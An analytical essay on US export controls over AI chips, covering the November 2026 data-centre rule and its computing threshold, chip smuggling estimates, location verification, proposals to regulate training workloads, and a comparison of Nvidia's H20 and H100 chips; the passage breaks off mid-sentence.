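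In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026, so the caps were never tested. Morrison Foerster notes that the announcement left companies unsure about parts of the rule that had only restated older guidance. One question was whether the licence requirement covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS clarified on 31 May 2026 that it does. Selling an H100 to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore requires a licence even if the chip never leaves Malaysia, though the subsidiary could still rent one from a Malaysian company.

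### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of that gap on 19 November 2026 with a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, the end-use control on data centres that provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from Macau or a Group D:5 country. It covers exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within one. The items include advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory shipped separately. BIS decides applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Commercial recommender systems are exempt.

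"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a set of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If linked sites were counted separately, an operator could stay under the threshold by putting 700 H100s in each of ten buildings, then connect them with fibre and sell the result as one machine. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

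Splitting a customer's computing among unconnected sites would hinder training more than inference. A company can divide a chatbot's users among these sites fairly easily, but it would struggle to keep one training run synchronised across them. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports the firm's view that Chinese laboratories may start training at home and running their models overseas.

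An exporter decides whether a customer counts as Chinese by where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, not by where its users are. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore counts, but a German carmaker whose engineers log in from Shanghai does not seem to. The control also covers indirect access, so a data centre cannot avoid it just by renting to a local middleman that serves Alibaba. BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

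The control also covers later changes of use. If a Thai data centre buys chips for Thai customers, its owner or operator cannot rent most of them to a Chinese company two years later without a licence. A manufacturer also cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign-made server. Export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here.

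Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That penalty seems to target their next order of chips, since the chips they own have already been exported. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. Qualifying shipments already in transit on 19 November have 30 days to arrive.

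The second part of the rule requires a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. The exemption for companies with US headquarters depends on monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*) and applies only to this destination requirement. An American cloud company can therefore receive chips in Johor without a licence, but it apparently still needs one under § 744.24 if it knows it will rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of them to a Chinese company.

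The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the term. The change has no technical meaning, and "advanced SI semiconductors" are the same AI chips as before.

A data centre in the United States falls outside the new control. BIS defined the control to cover data centres "wherever located", but it requires a licence only for an export, a shipment between foreign countries or a transfer within a foreign country, so a sale to a data centre in Virginia does not need one. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

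Renting chips in America to Chinese companies is a problem for anyone who thinks the danger lies in who controls the computing power, because a model trained in Virginia is as useful in Hangzhou as one trained in Johor. A reasonable defence is that American officials can subpoena a data-centre operator in Virginia, inspect it and order it to cut off a customer. Some people would like to send Chinese demand there. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, explores a scenario in which President Trump steers Chinese companies' remote access to the big American cloud providers. The Remote Access Security Act could cover these rentals because it would regulate remote access whether or not a chip leaves the country.

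### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The threshold equals about 758 H100s. The 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 would take about five months on that many chips. DeepSeek used H800s, and the H100's faster links might shorten the run somewhat. A Chinese company that rents just under the threshold can therefore repeat one of the best-known training runs of 2024 without anybody needing a licence under § 744.24.

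Newer equipment reaches the threshold with fewer chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 accelerators, each with a TPP of about 40,000, or about 2.9 million in total. Four racks are under the threshold and five exceed it. At the threshold, the V3 run would again take about five months if the chips reached the same share of their peak speed. The later GB300 is no faster at 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic but is 50% faster at 4-bit. Because TPP is based on the highest figure, it rises to about 60,000 per accelerator, and three racks exceed the threshold. But V3's training did not use 4-bit arithmetic, so the same run on 12,000,000 TPP of GB300s would take about seven and a half months.

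For the generation after that, Vera Rubin, Nvidia advertises separate 4-bit rates for training and inference. A rack comes to about 10 million TPP at the training rate and 14 million at the inference rate, so a single rack might exceed the threshold. Unless BIS raises the threshold, a control meant for large clusters will gradually extend to individual machines.

The threshold measures a quantity of hardware. TPP is a rate, so the amount of work done also depends on how long the chips run. The 758 H100s could spend five months training V3, or they could serve it to users, processing about a million tokens per second at a tenth of their peak speed. Both uses count as 12,000,000 TPP, as would leaving the chips idle while a Chinese customer had access to them.

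Limiting quantity still restricts what a customer can train. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, would take roughly 12 years on a cluster at the threshold with the same efficiency. So the limit largely rules out training the biggest models from scratch on one rented cluster below the threshold, but it leaves room for smaller runs, fine-tuning and a great deal of inference. BIS got this result without having to define any of these workloads. *Where the Chips Fall*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, sums up the assumption behind the 2022 controls as "performance = quality × quantity". The per-chip thresholds restricted quality, and § 744.24 restricts quantity.

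### How much Chinese companies rent and smuggle

Renting chips abroad was legal, so Chinese companies had little reason to hide it. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI firms rented them. The release of Kimi K3, a strong model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to the practice.

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). US officials also suspect it of smuggling chips into China. A company with chips in Malaysia could lawfully rent them to Chinese companies, but it would commit a crime if it moved the same chips to China without a licence.

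Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably" make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Rhodium Group's scenarios imply a similar share. If the US government enforced the controls on remote access and smuggling and also withdrew the H200 licences, Rhodium expects that the United States would have 12 times China's computing power in 2027, rather than 6 times. With American capacity unchanged, Chinese companies would have half the computing power they would otherwise have. The agreement only modestly supports either figure, because Rhodium also counts the H200s and the two estimates may draw on the same data.

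In November, SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, not counting chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). Outsiders cannot easily check the figure because it comes from the firm's own model of where every AI chip goes, which SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

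In December, Nanos and colleagues published some evidence that outsiders can check. Chinese customs recorded servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan recorded sending to China. Much of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures and an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The mismatch shows that servers reach China through third countries, but it does not establish that anyone broke the law, partly because the customs category includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

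Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is what a server full of advanced AI chips costs and far more than an ordinary one. SemiAnalysis estimates the value of these shipments visible in public trade data at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of the expensive servers may have contained licensed chips, though few licensed H200s had reached the mainland.

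At $400,000 each, the $11 billion would buy about 27,500 servers. If each held eight of Nvidia's B200s and drew 14 kilowatts, together they would use about 0.4 gigawatts, only about a quarter of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate. The rest would have to come from earlier years or from routes that these statistics don't cover. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but their public article gives no figure for them. Diversion probably amounts to billions of dollars a year, but the total remains very uncertain.

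### Checking where a chip is

One way to detect smuggled chips is to require chips to prove where they are. In the most developed method, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server measures how long the exchange took, and because signals can't travel faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be.

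Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and nothing travels faster than about 300. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed therefore gives the greatest distance at which the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Johor, just across the border. The southern tip of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal needs about 13 milliseconds to get there and back. If the chip's reply arrives in 3 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

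An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its response, but cannot make it seem closer. Relaying the message through a computer in Johor does not help a smuggler, because the signal still has to travel to the real chip and back. Routers and indirect cables add delay, so honest owners sometimes fail the test, and verification needs trusted servers fairly close to the data centres. Anyone who extracted the chip's key could also defeat the method by responding from a computer in Johor while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Owners can also disconnect a chip, and a missing response may mean smuggling, a power cut or a scrapped server.

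The Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to have a location verification mechanism before export, starting 180 days after the law took effect. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a version in the House. Nvidia had built optional location verification software by the end of 2025.

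Location verification would help address diversion, the reason BIS gave for adding the five countries, but it would do almost nothing to help enforce § 744.24. A chip in Johor that Alibaba rents is where its owner said it would be, so it passes every location check. Investigators cannot tell from a signal's timing who is logged in, who owns the customer or what the chip is computing. To find out, they need contracts, payment records and the data centre's cooperation.

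### Objections to following the user

Much of the criticism concerns delays and lost business. Tracing a customer's ownership through several countries is slow, and because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, a cautious company may turn away anyone who looks doubtful. This seems to have happened within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and that banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis, as cited by AIAIAI.FYI, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. According to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026), the Malaysian projects most at risk depend on Chinese demand, but a general halt in shipments also hurts operators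 without any Chinese customers.

Defenders can answer that the threshold spares small customers. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, someone renting 758 H100s pays about $1.1 million a month, and a cloud company should know who is spending that much. This is a fair reply to concerns about the cost of checking customers, but it does not help a Malaysian operator whose supplier has stopped delivering.

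Other governments object to an American agency deciding whom a company in their country may serve with equipment it already owns. Singapore began reviewing the rule as soon as it appeared, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures. Americans usually answer that a seller may attach conditions to its own technology and that nobody has to buy it, but this would be more persuasive if the conditions were the same for everyone. In Malaysia an American cloud company can receive chips without a licence while its Malaysian competitor has to apply for one, which looks like protection for American business. BIS has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion,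 although it will need their help to inspect data centres.

The headquarters test gives Chinese companies a reason to rent through firms that do not look Chinese. Megaspeed was a Singaporean company on paper. The wording on indirect access covers such arrangements, but someone still has to discover them, and a new company with a nominee director will not volunteer the name of its real customer. A user rule is much weaker than a hardware threshold in this respect. The size of the clusters helps a little, because an order for a thousand accelerators from a new company with no other business is an obvious warning sign.

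Ownership checks would also miss uses in which no Chinese company is the customer. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure abroad gives Chinese models a platform from which to spread. For example, a Thai company might download a Chinese model and run it for Thai users on rented H100s. Someone who worries about Chinese companies' access to computing power may not mind this, but it matters to anyone who wants to limit the reach of Chinese AI.

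Finally, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not be able to enforce the rule. It already struggled to police shipments, and now it must also monitor data centres all over the world for as long as they operate. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this was unprecedented.

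The best reply to this objection is that Nvidia, Dell and the banks stopped shipments and loans before BIS had brought a case under the new rule, because they did not want to be the first case. A small agency can achieve a lot this way if companies expect it to act against offenders, but BIS's record gives them reason to doubt that. According to Rhodium Group, reports emerged in November that the Commerce Department had paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department had also reportedly held up for months a proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that face special licence requirements. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list on 23 November 2026, more than a year after newspapers first reported the smuggling suspicions.

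## The case for controlling the workload

The November 2026 threshold counts a thousand H100s the same whether Alibaba trains a new language model on them or answers shoppers' questions with an old one. Supporters of workload controls think this is a mistake. A government worried that a rival will build frontier models, the most capable of their day, can restrict the training that produces them and allow ordinary use.

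Such a rule would affect few customers, because training runs on that scale are rare. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million. A cloud company probably knows each of its few customers who train at this scale. The rule would not affect the many more customers who use models to translate documents or sort invoices.

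Chipmakers add that lost sales also harm security. SIA (2024) told BIS that overseas markets account for more than 80 per cent of US semiconductor sales, and that American companies need this income to fund the research that keeps them ahead. The figure covers every kind of chip, including many that nobody proposes to restrict, so it is weak evidence of how much research the AI controls put at risk.

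A rule on training should also be easier to defend to allies. When the AI Diffusion Rule gave Switzerland and Poland quotas, their governments could reasonably object that their hospitals and banks had done nothing wrong. SIA complained that the quotas applied to mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". A government that restricted only giant training runs could tell allies that their hospitals and banks were unaffected.

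### Who has made the argument

In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary under President Biden, told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, since most would go to commercial uses, but not the most powerful ones, which would let China train frontier models. The rules still relied on hardware thresholds, so Raimondo was limiting chips as a way to limit training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has stated similar aims. In 2023 it wrote that it had tried not to "unduly interfere with commercial trade". When it announced the November 2026 rule, it said the United States wanted the world to adopt American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes".

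Nvidia has also defended a chip for China by pointing to its use. In July 2025 it promoted a new graphics processor that complied with the rules as ideal for simulating factories and warehouses. Journalists and analysts often called another Nvidia chip, the H20, an inference chip, but Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, did not rely mainly on its use to defend its sale. He told CNBC that month that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology.

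This argument about dependence is often combined with the case for workload controls, but it supports looser controls on training too. Rhodium Group attributes it to Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, and to other technology figures, who say that tighter controls would speed up China's progress towards self-reliance. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers on American chips, their training runs matter at least as much as their chatbots, because developers commit to a chipmaker's software when they build a model. Beijing has also weakened the argument by keeping most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland.

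In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies identify customers who rent enough computing power for frontier models, much as banks identify account holders. They argued that this could be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's computing use or cut it off at any time. A chipmaker can do neither after selling a chip.

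### A duty to report training: the January 2024 proposal

People use "workload rule" to mean a duty to report a computing job, a ban on one, or an exemption for one. The US government has tried some version of each.

On 29 January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some of those customers' training runs. A provider would have 15 days to report any foreign customer's transaction that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, such as finding weaknesses in software. The provider would have to identify the customer and its means of payment, estimate the number of operations in the run, and describe how the customer protected the model's parameters from theft. Providers would also have to collect reports from foreign companies that resold their services.

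The words "could result" would have made the duty easier to follow, because a provider would not have had to establish that training had taken place. But they could also have led it to report a customer who rented an enormous cluster just to run models. The proposal would also have required a provider to report a customer who rented chips for something else and later changed the arrangement so that it could train such a model.

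BIS left the exact threshold for later. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had called for the reporting duty, set an interim threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s running at their 16-bit rate, and few if any clusters that large existed when Biden signed the order. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ operations, so nobody would have had to report it.

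The proposal relied on emergency economic powers instead of export law. It would therefore have applied to an American provider's data centre in Virginia, which the November 2026 control does not cover. It would not have applied to a Malaysian company renting out its own chips, unless the company was reselling an American service.

Officials would have learned from the reports who was training what and could then have decided whether to act, though a report alone would not have stopped a training run. Another part of the proposal would have let the Commerce Department restrict particular foreign customers or countries.

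BIS took comments until April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction behind the reporting duty. The identity checks came from a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021, but BIS does not appear to have finalized them either.

### Training as a warning sign: the May 2025 policy statement

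BIS returned to training on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes three acts that may require a licence:

- exporting or transferring advanced chips to anyone, such as a cloud provider, while knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country
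- transferring chips that a cloud provider already has, while knowing that the recipient will train models for such a company
- providing support as a "U.S. person", through a contract, service or job, while knowing that the work will or may assist such training.

For example, Dell might sell servers to a data centre in Johor that trains models for a laboratory in Beijing. Or the data centre might reassign servers from a local bank to the same laboratory. BIS counts a change of end use or end user within a country as a transfer. Or an American engineer might fix the laboratory's training software.

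None of these acts requires a licence just because a Chinese company is training a model. The exporter must also know that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as a two-step test. The exporter first assesses whether the chips will train a model for a customer from China or another D:5 country. If so, that is a red flag, and the exporter must investigate further. It then assesses whether it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the model will have one of those uses.

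If Alibaba had rented chips in Johor in 2025 to train a shopping assistant, the supplier would have had to resolve a red flag. Under this policy, it could have gone ahead without a licence if an honest investigation found no link to weapons or military intelligence. Chinese companies could therefore continue to rent chips abroad for commercial training.

Inference could also require a licence. As Morrison Foerster explains, the underlying controls apply to any item that a company knows may have a weapons or military-intelligence use. A supplier that knew its chips would only run a finished model for Chinese military intelligence would therefore need a licence. In practice, the policy made training a reason for suspicion, but the prohibition still depended on the model's purpose.

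BIS defined training in a footnote as feeding large quantities of data into a model while using "optimization algorithms" to evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. This clearly covers the main phase of training and seems to cover reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether fine-tuning on a few thousand examples involves "large quantities" of data. Running one model to write training data for another does not meet the definition, but an American who helped with this might still be providing support that "may assist" training.

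The checks that BIS recommended reveal more about customers than about workloads. The red flags that Morrison Foerster picks out include a customer who received no such chips before October 2022, an unknown delivery address, and an address shared with a company on a US screening list. A supplier that finds none of these has learned very little about what the chips will compute. BIS also suggested site visits, independent auditors and signed statements about end use.

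In the policy, BIS went further than the licence requirement and warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses for Chinese parties, even if the companies had broken no rule. Almost any capable general-purpose model could support military intelligence in some way, so a cautious data-centre operator had reason to avoid Chinese training customers altogether.

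### A proposed ban on large training runs

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a much stricter version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop every country, including the United States, from building AI far more capable than people until developers can do so safely.

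Under one proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could still use existing models. The upper limit is less than a third of the computation DeepSeek used to train V3, and a hundredth of the interim threshold for the American reporting requirement.

Such an agreement would avoid one complaint about export controls, because its limits would also bind the countries that wrote it. Scher and colleagues do not think a limit on training would be enough, so they would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so an unmonitored cluster could not break the limit quickly. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research, partly because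 better methods could let developers build more dangerous models with less computing. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Their proposal is therefore evidence that a ban on training can still allow inference, but also that its supporters expect to need extensive control over hardware. Someone who favors workload rules because they interfere less with business would get little of that benefit from it.

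### The exemption for recommender systems

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for chips that would provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. It exempted one workload, "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media platforms, because it said these functions "do not pose the same national security threat".

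The rule's summary and opening list of changes give those two examples but no definition. A shop that suggests shoes and an app that chooses the next video clearly qualify. It is less clear whether the exemption covers software that selects advertisements, a search engine that ranks results for each user, or a filter that removes banned videos before the recommender can show them. Without a precise definition, a data centre would have to decide such cases itself or ask BIS.

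A typical recommender works in two stages. A fast model picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos or products, and a slower one estimates how likely the user is to watch or buy each of them. Both models learn from records of users' past behaviour. Because new items arrive constantly and tastes change, companies have to keep training the models. In 2022 engineers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described a system called Monolith that kept learning from users' behaviour while serving them.

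The exemption therefore covers training as well as inference. A Chinese company may apparently train a very large model on an exempt cluster, as long as it is a recommendation model. BIS has distinguished between applications, and the usual argument for workload controls doesn't explain this distinction because it only supports stopping training while allowing inference.

ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and the video company Kuaishou are the obvious beneficiaries, along with the data centres that serve them and the companies that sell those data centres chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI get no direct benefit, because recommendation is not their business. A company that runs both recommenders and language models can gain twice, by moving its recommenders to exempt chips abroad and using the chips this frees at home to train language models. CSET's warning about exempting CPUs applies here too.

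The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) reason for the exemption is sound if the threat is a model that can help design weapons or break into computers, since a model that only ranks videos can do neither. But BIS also lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers that justify the rule, and a recommender determines which videos hundreds of millions of people see. In 2024 Congress was worried enough about this to pass a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or face a ban.

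The technical line between recommenders and language models is also becoming less clear. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), by Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta, describes a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters. It treats a person's past actions as a sequence and predicts the next one, much as a language model does with words. It cannot write computer code, because it has learned from clicks and purchases, but the hardware and much of the software it needs would also suit a language model.

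### What a company has to know

| Kind of rule | Example | What the company has to know | What happens if it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report a job | January 2024 proposal | The customer is foreign, and its rental could result in a large training run | Officials receive no report, and the job goes ahead |
| Ban on a job | May 2025 policy statement | The chips will train a model for a company from Macau or a D:5 country, and the model will serve weapons or military intelligence | The job goes ahead without a licence, unless the company ignored warning signs |
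| Exemption for a job | November 2026 rule | The Chinese customer will use the computing power for a commercial recommender system | The company cannot safely rely on the exemption and needs a licence above the threshold |

A customer who wants an exemption has a reason to provide evidence of its workload, while a customer who might be subject to a ban has a reason to reveal as little as possible. Under a ban, a data centre that cannot tell whether a Chinese customer is training a model for military intelligence, and has not ignored any evidence, has no knowledge of a forbidden use. Under an exemption for recommenders, a data centre that cannot tell whether the customer is running one has no good basis for claiming the exemption.

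This makes exemptions safer for a government that worries about missing something. They are less attractive to people who support workload controls for the sake of trade, because every harmless use officials did not foresee still requires a licence. For example, a Chinese hospital group that rented 800 H100s abroad to analyse scans would be above the threshold and outside the exemption.

### A video platform changes its plans

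Suppose a Chinese video platform rents 2,000 H100s in Japan, which is not one of the five countries BIS singled out for diversion risk. The cluster has about 31.6 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold. The platform signs a statement that it will use the chips only to recommend videos. If the exporter and the data centre have no reason to doubt this, the chips can go to Japan without a licence under § 744.24.

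A year later, the platform uses 1,000 of the chips to run a language model that answers viewers' questions. This is inference, so a ban on training would not affect it. But a chatbot is not a recommender system, and 1,000 H100s exceed the threshold on their own. Since the control also covers later changes of use, as Morrison Foerster notes, the data centre would seem to need a licence before allowing the chatbot.

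The data centre may not find out that the use has changed, because the platform already has access to the machines and can load the new software itself. The exporter is probably not liable, because its liability depends on what it knew when it shipped the chips. The data centre is at greater risk, because it still supplies the computing power and cannot deliberately ignore signs of the change. If the platform advertises its new chatbot in Japan, for example, the data centre should probably ask the platform about it.

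Whether the data centre needs a licence is less certain if the platform uses only 500 chips for the chatbot. Those chips total 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold, but the platform still has access to all 31.6 million. The data centre needs a licence if one non-exempt job makes the whole cluster count towards the total, but not if BIS leaves exempt computing out.

The language model might also write a description of each new video, which the recommender would use to find viewers for it. The platform could reasonably count this as part of its recommender system. But the same model could answer questions or write software with no change to its parameters, so the exemption would depend on which requests the platform sent it.

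Or the platform might share the cluster by time. Fewer people watch videos late at night, so it could use all 2,000 chips to train a language model for six hours a night, save the model's progress and return the chips to the recommender by morning. That would provide 12,000 chip-hours a night, enough to reach the 2.788 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 in less than eight months of training, while the cluster spent three-quarters of its time on an exempt job.

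### Relying on the customer's word

The main objection to workload rules is that they depend on what the customer says. A Chinese company that wants to train a frontier model can sign a form saying it will use the chips to recommend videos, and the exporter may be unable to check. BIS already relies on similar promises from buyers of H200-class chips. The policy in the Federal Register requires these buyers to police their remote users as well as themselves.

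Supporters can reply that export controls have long worked this way for goods with both civil and military uses. Phosgene is a raw material for plastics, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. An American company that wants to export it to a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention must first obtain a certificate from that country's government. In the certificate, the government names the end users, states what they will use the chemical for and promises that they will not pass it on. The certificate isn't foolproof, but it gives officials a specific promise to investigate and makes a lie easier to punish.

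The comparison supports end-use promises in general, but chips are a harder case. A plastics factory uses up its phosgene, and an inspector can compare what it bought with what it made. A chip can train a language model one day and recommend videos the next without changing physically. Governments also issue phosgene certificates, and it is hard to imagine the Chinese or Japanese government certifying every job on a private cluster.

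Egan and Heim emphasised that a supplier keeps control of the chips it rents out, which is an advantage over chemicals. Nobody can take back phosgene that a factory has turned into a weapon, but a data centre can disconnect a customer within minutes. If disconnected, a platform that depends on thousands of rented chips to serve its users would lose far more than its language model. This threat could make the customer's promise credible, provided that the data centre has a realistic chance of discovering a breach. If the customer owns the chips and the building, nobody else can disconnect them, and the promise is much less credible.

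## Whether hardware can serve inference without serving training

If chips could run models but not train them, a customer's promise not to train on them would matter much less. A government could then let companies sell inference hardware freely, because a limit on the chips' capability would prevent training without a rule on workloads. Nvidia's H20 came closer to being such a chip than anything else the company sold to China in large numbers.

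### The H20 and the H100

This table compares the two chips, and its last three rows apply the earlier formulas to the example model with 30 billion parameters.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Links between accelerators (GB/s) | 900 | 900 |
| Text generation for one user (tokens per second) | 56 | 67 |
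| Time to read a 2,000-token prompt (seconds) | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Time for 1,000 chips to train the model on 3 trillion tokens, at 40 per cent of peak (days) | 16 | 106 |

The H20 reads the model's parameters in 15 milliseconds for each token it generates, while the H100 takes 18. The H20 is slower at the arithmetic, taking about 0.4 milliseconds instead of 0.06, but this adds little to the total time. Training depends mainly on arithmetic, so the H20 is 6.7 times slower for training.

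The H20 loses its advantage over the H100 when it serves many people at once. With 37 simultaneous users, its arithmetic takes as long as its memory reads, a point the H100 reaches at about 300. Above roughly 44 users, the H100 produces more tokens in total, and at 100 users it produces more than twice as many. Long conversations help the H20 because it can hold more records of earlier tokens and reread them faster. After loading the model, the H20 has 36 gigabytes left for these records and the H100 has 20.

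IFP argued for a ban on the H20 using the estimate that it is 20 per cent faster at inference, but that estimate is for small batches. Somala's *Ban the H20* reports that with small batches the chip delivers up to 20 per cent more tokens per second, with 25 per cent less delay between them.

Tests of large-scale serving favour the H100. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes running DeepSeek-R1 at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, on servers with eight H20s each. A server could read 16,500 tokens per second or write 5,700. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 and 22,300 for H100 servers, three to four times as many. The H100 probably does lead in this kind of work, although the comparison is biased against the H20 because the H100 test used prompts half as long and Ant Group was also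 trying to keep delays short for its users.

Software can also change which chip is better. Somala notes that DeepSeek's attention method shrinks the conversation records by more than 90 per cent, so short and medium-length conversations depend less on memory and more on arithmetic, which favours the H100. Engineers have still kept finding uses for the H20. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (August 2026) describes storing most of a new model's parameters in 4-bit form to save memory on H20s, even though the chip has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic.

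### Pre-training on H20s

An H20 can train a model because the backward pass, like the forward pass, consists mainly of matrix multiplications. Any chip that can multiply matrices and store the results can run both passes, though training on a slower chip takes more time or more chips.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL-Hex*, compared training on the H20 with training on the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, using models of up to 14 billion parameters. At rental prices of $5.28 an hour for the H800 and $1.85 for the H20, training cost 3.12 times as much per token on the H20. An H800 therefore trained about nine times as fast as an H20, a bigger gap than their peak speeds suggest. One reason is that the same job needs many more H20s, and coordinating them slows training.

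At that ratio, DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million H800-hours would become about 25 million H20-hours. A cluster of 20,000 H20s, 2 per cent of the million or more that Nvidia made in 2024, could finish the run in about 52 days. It might take much longer, because a cluster of that size would probably lose more time to coordination than the small ones Yan and colleagues tested. Tripling the cost could easily stop a start-up, but Alibaba or the Chinese government could afford it.

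The limit on arithmetic therefore made pre-training on legal chips more expensive but did not prevent it. Supporters of the 2023 thresholds could reasonably call that a success, since export controls usually aim to raise a rival's costs. But pre-training is one part of training, and the H20 is much better at some of the others.

### One step of reinforcement learning

*INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report by the company Prime Intellect on a model with 32 billion parameters, describes a typical setup for reinforcement learning. In each round, the model attempted 256 problems in mathematics and programming 16 times each. These attempts are ordinary inference, and *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers run them with the same software they use to serve customers.

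Next, a program scores the attempts by checking the answers or running the code. In a common method, it then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

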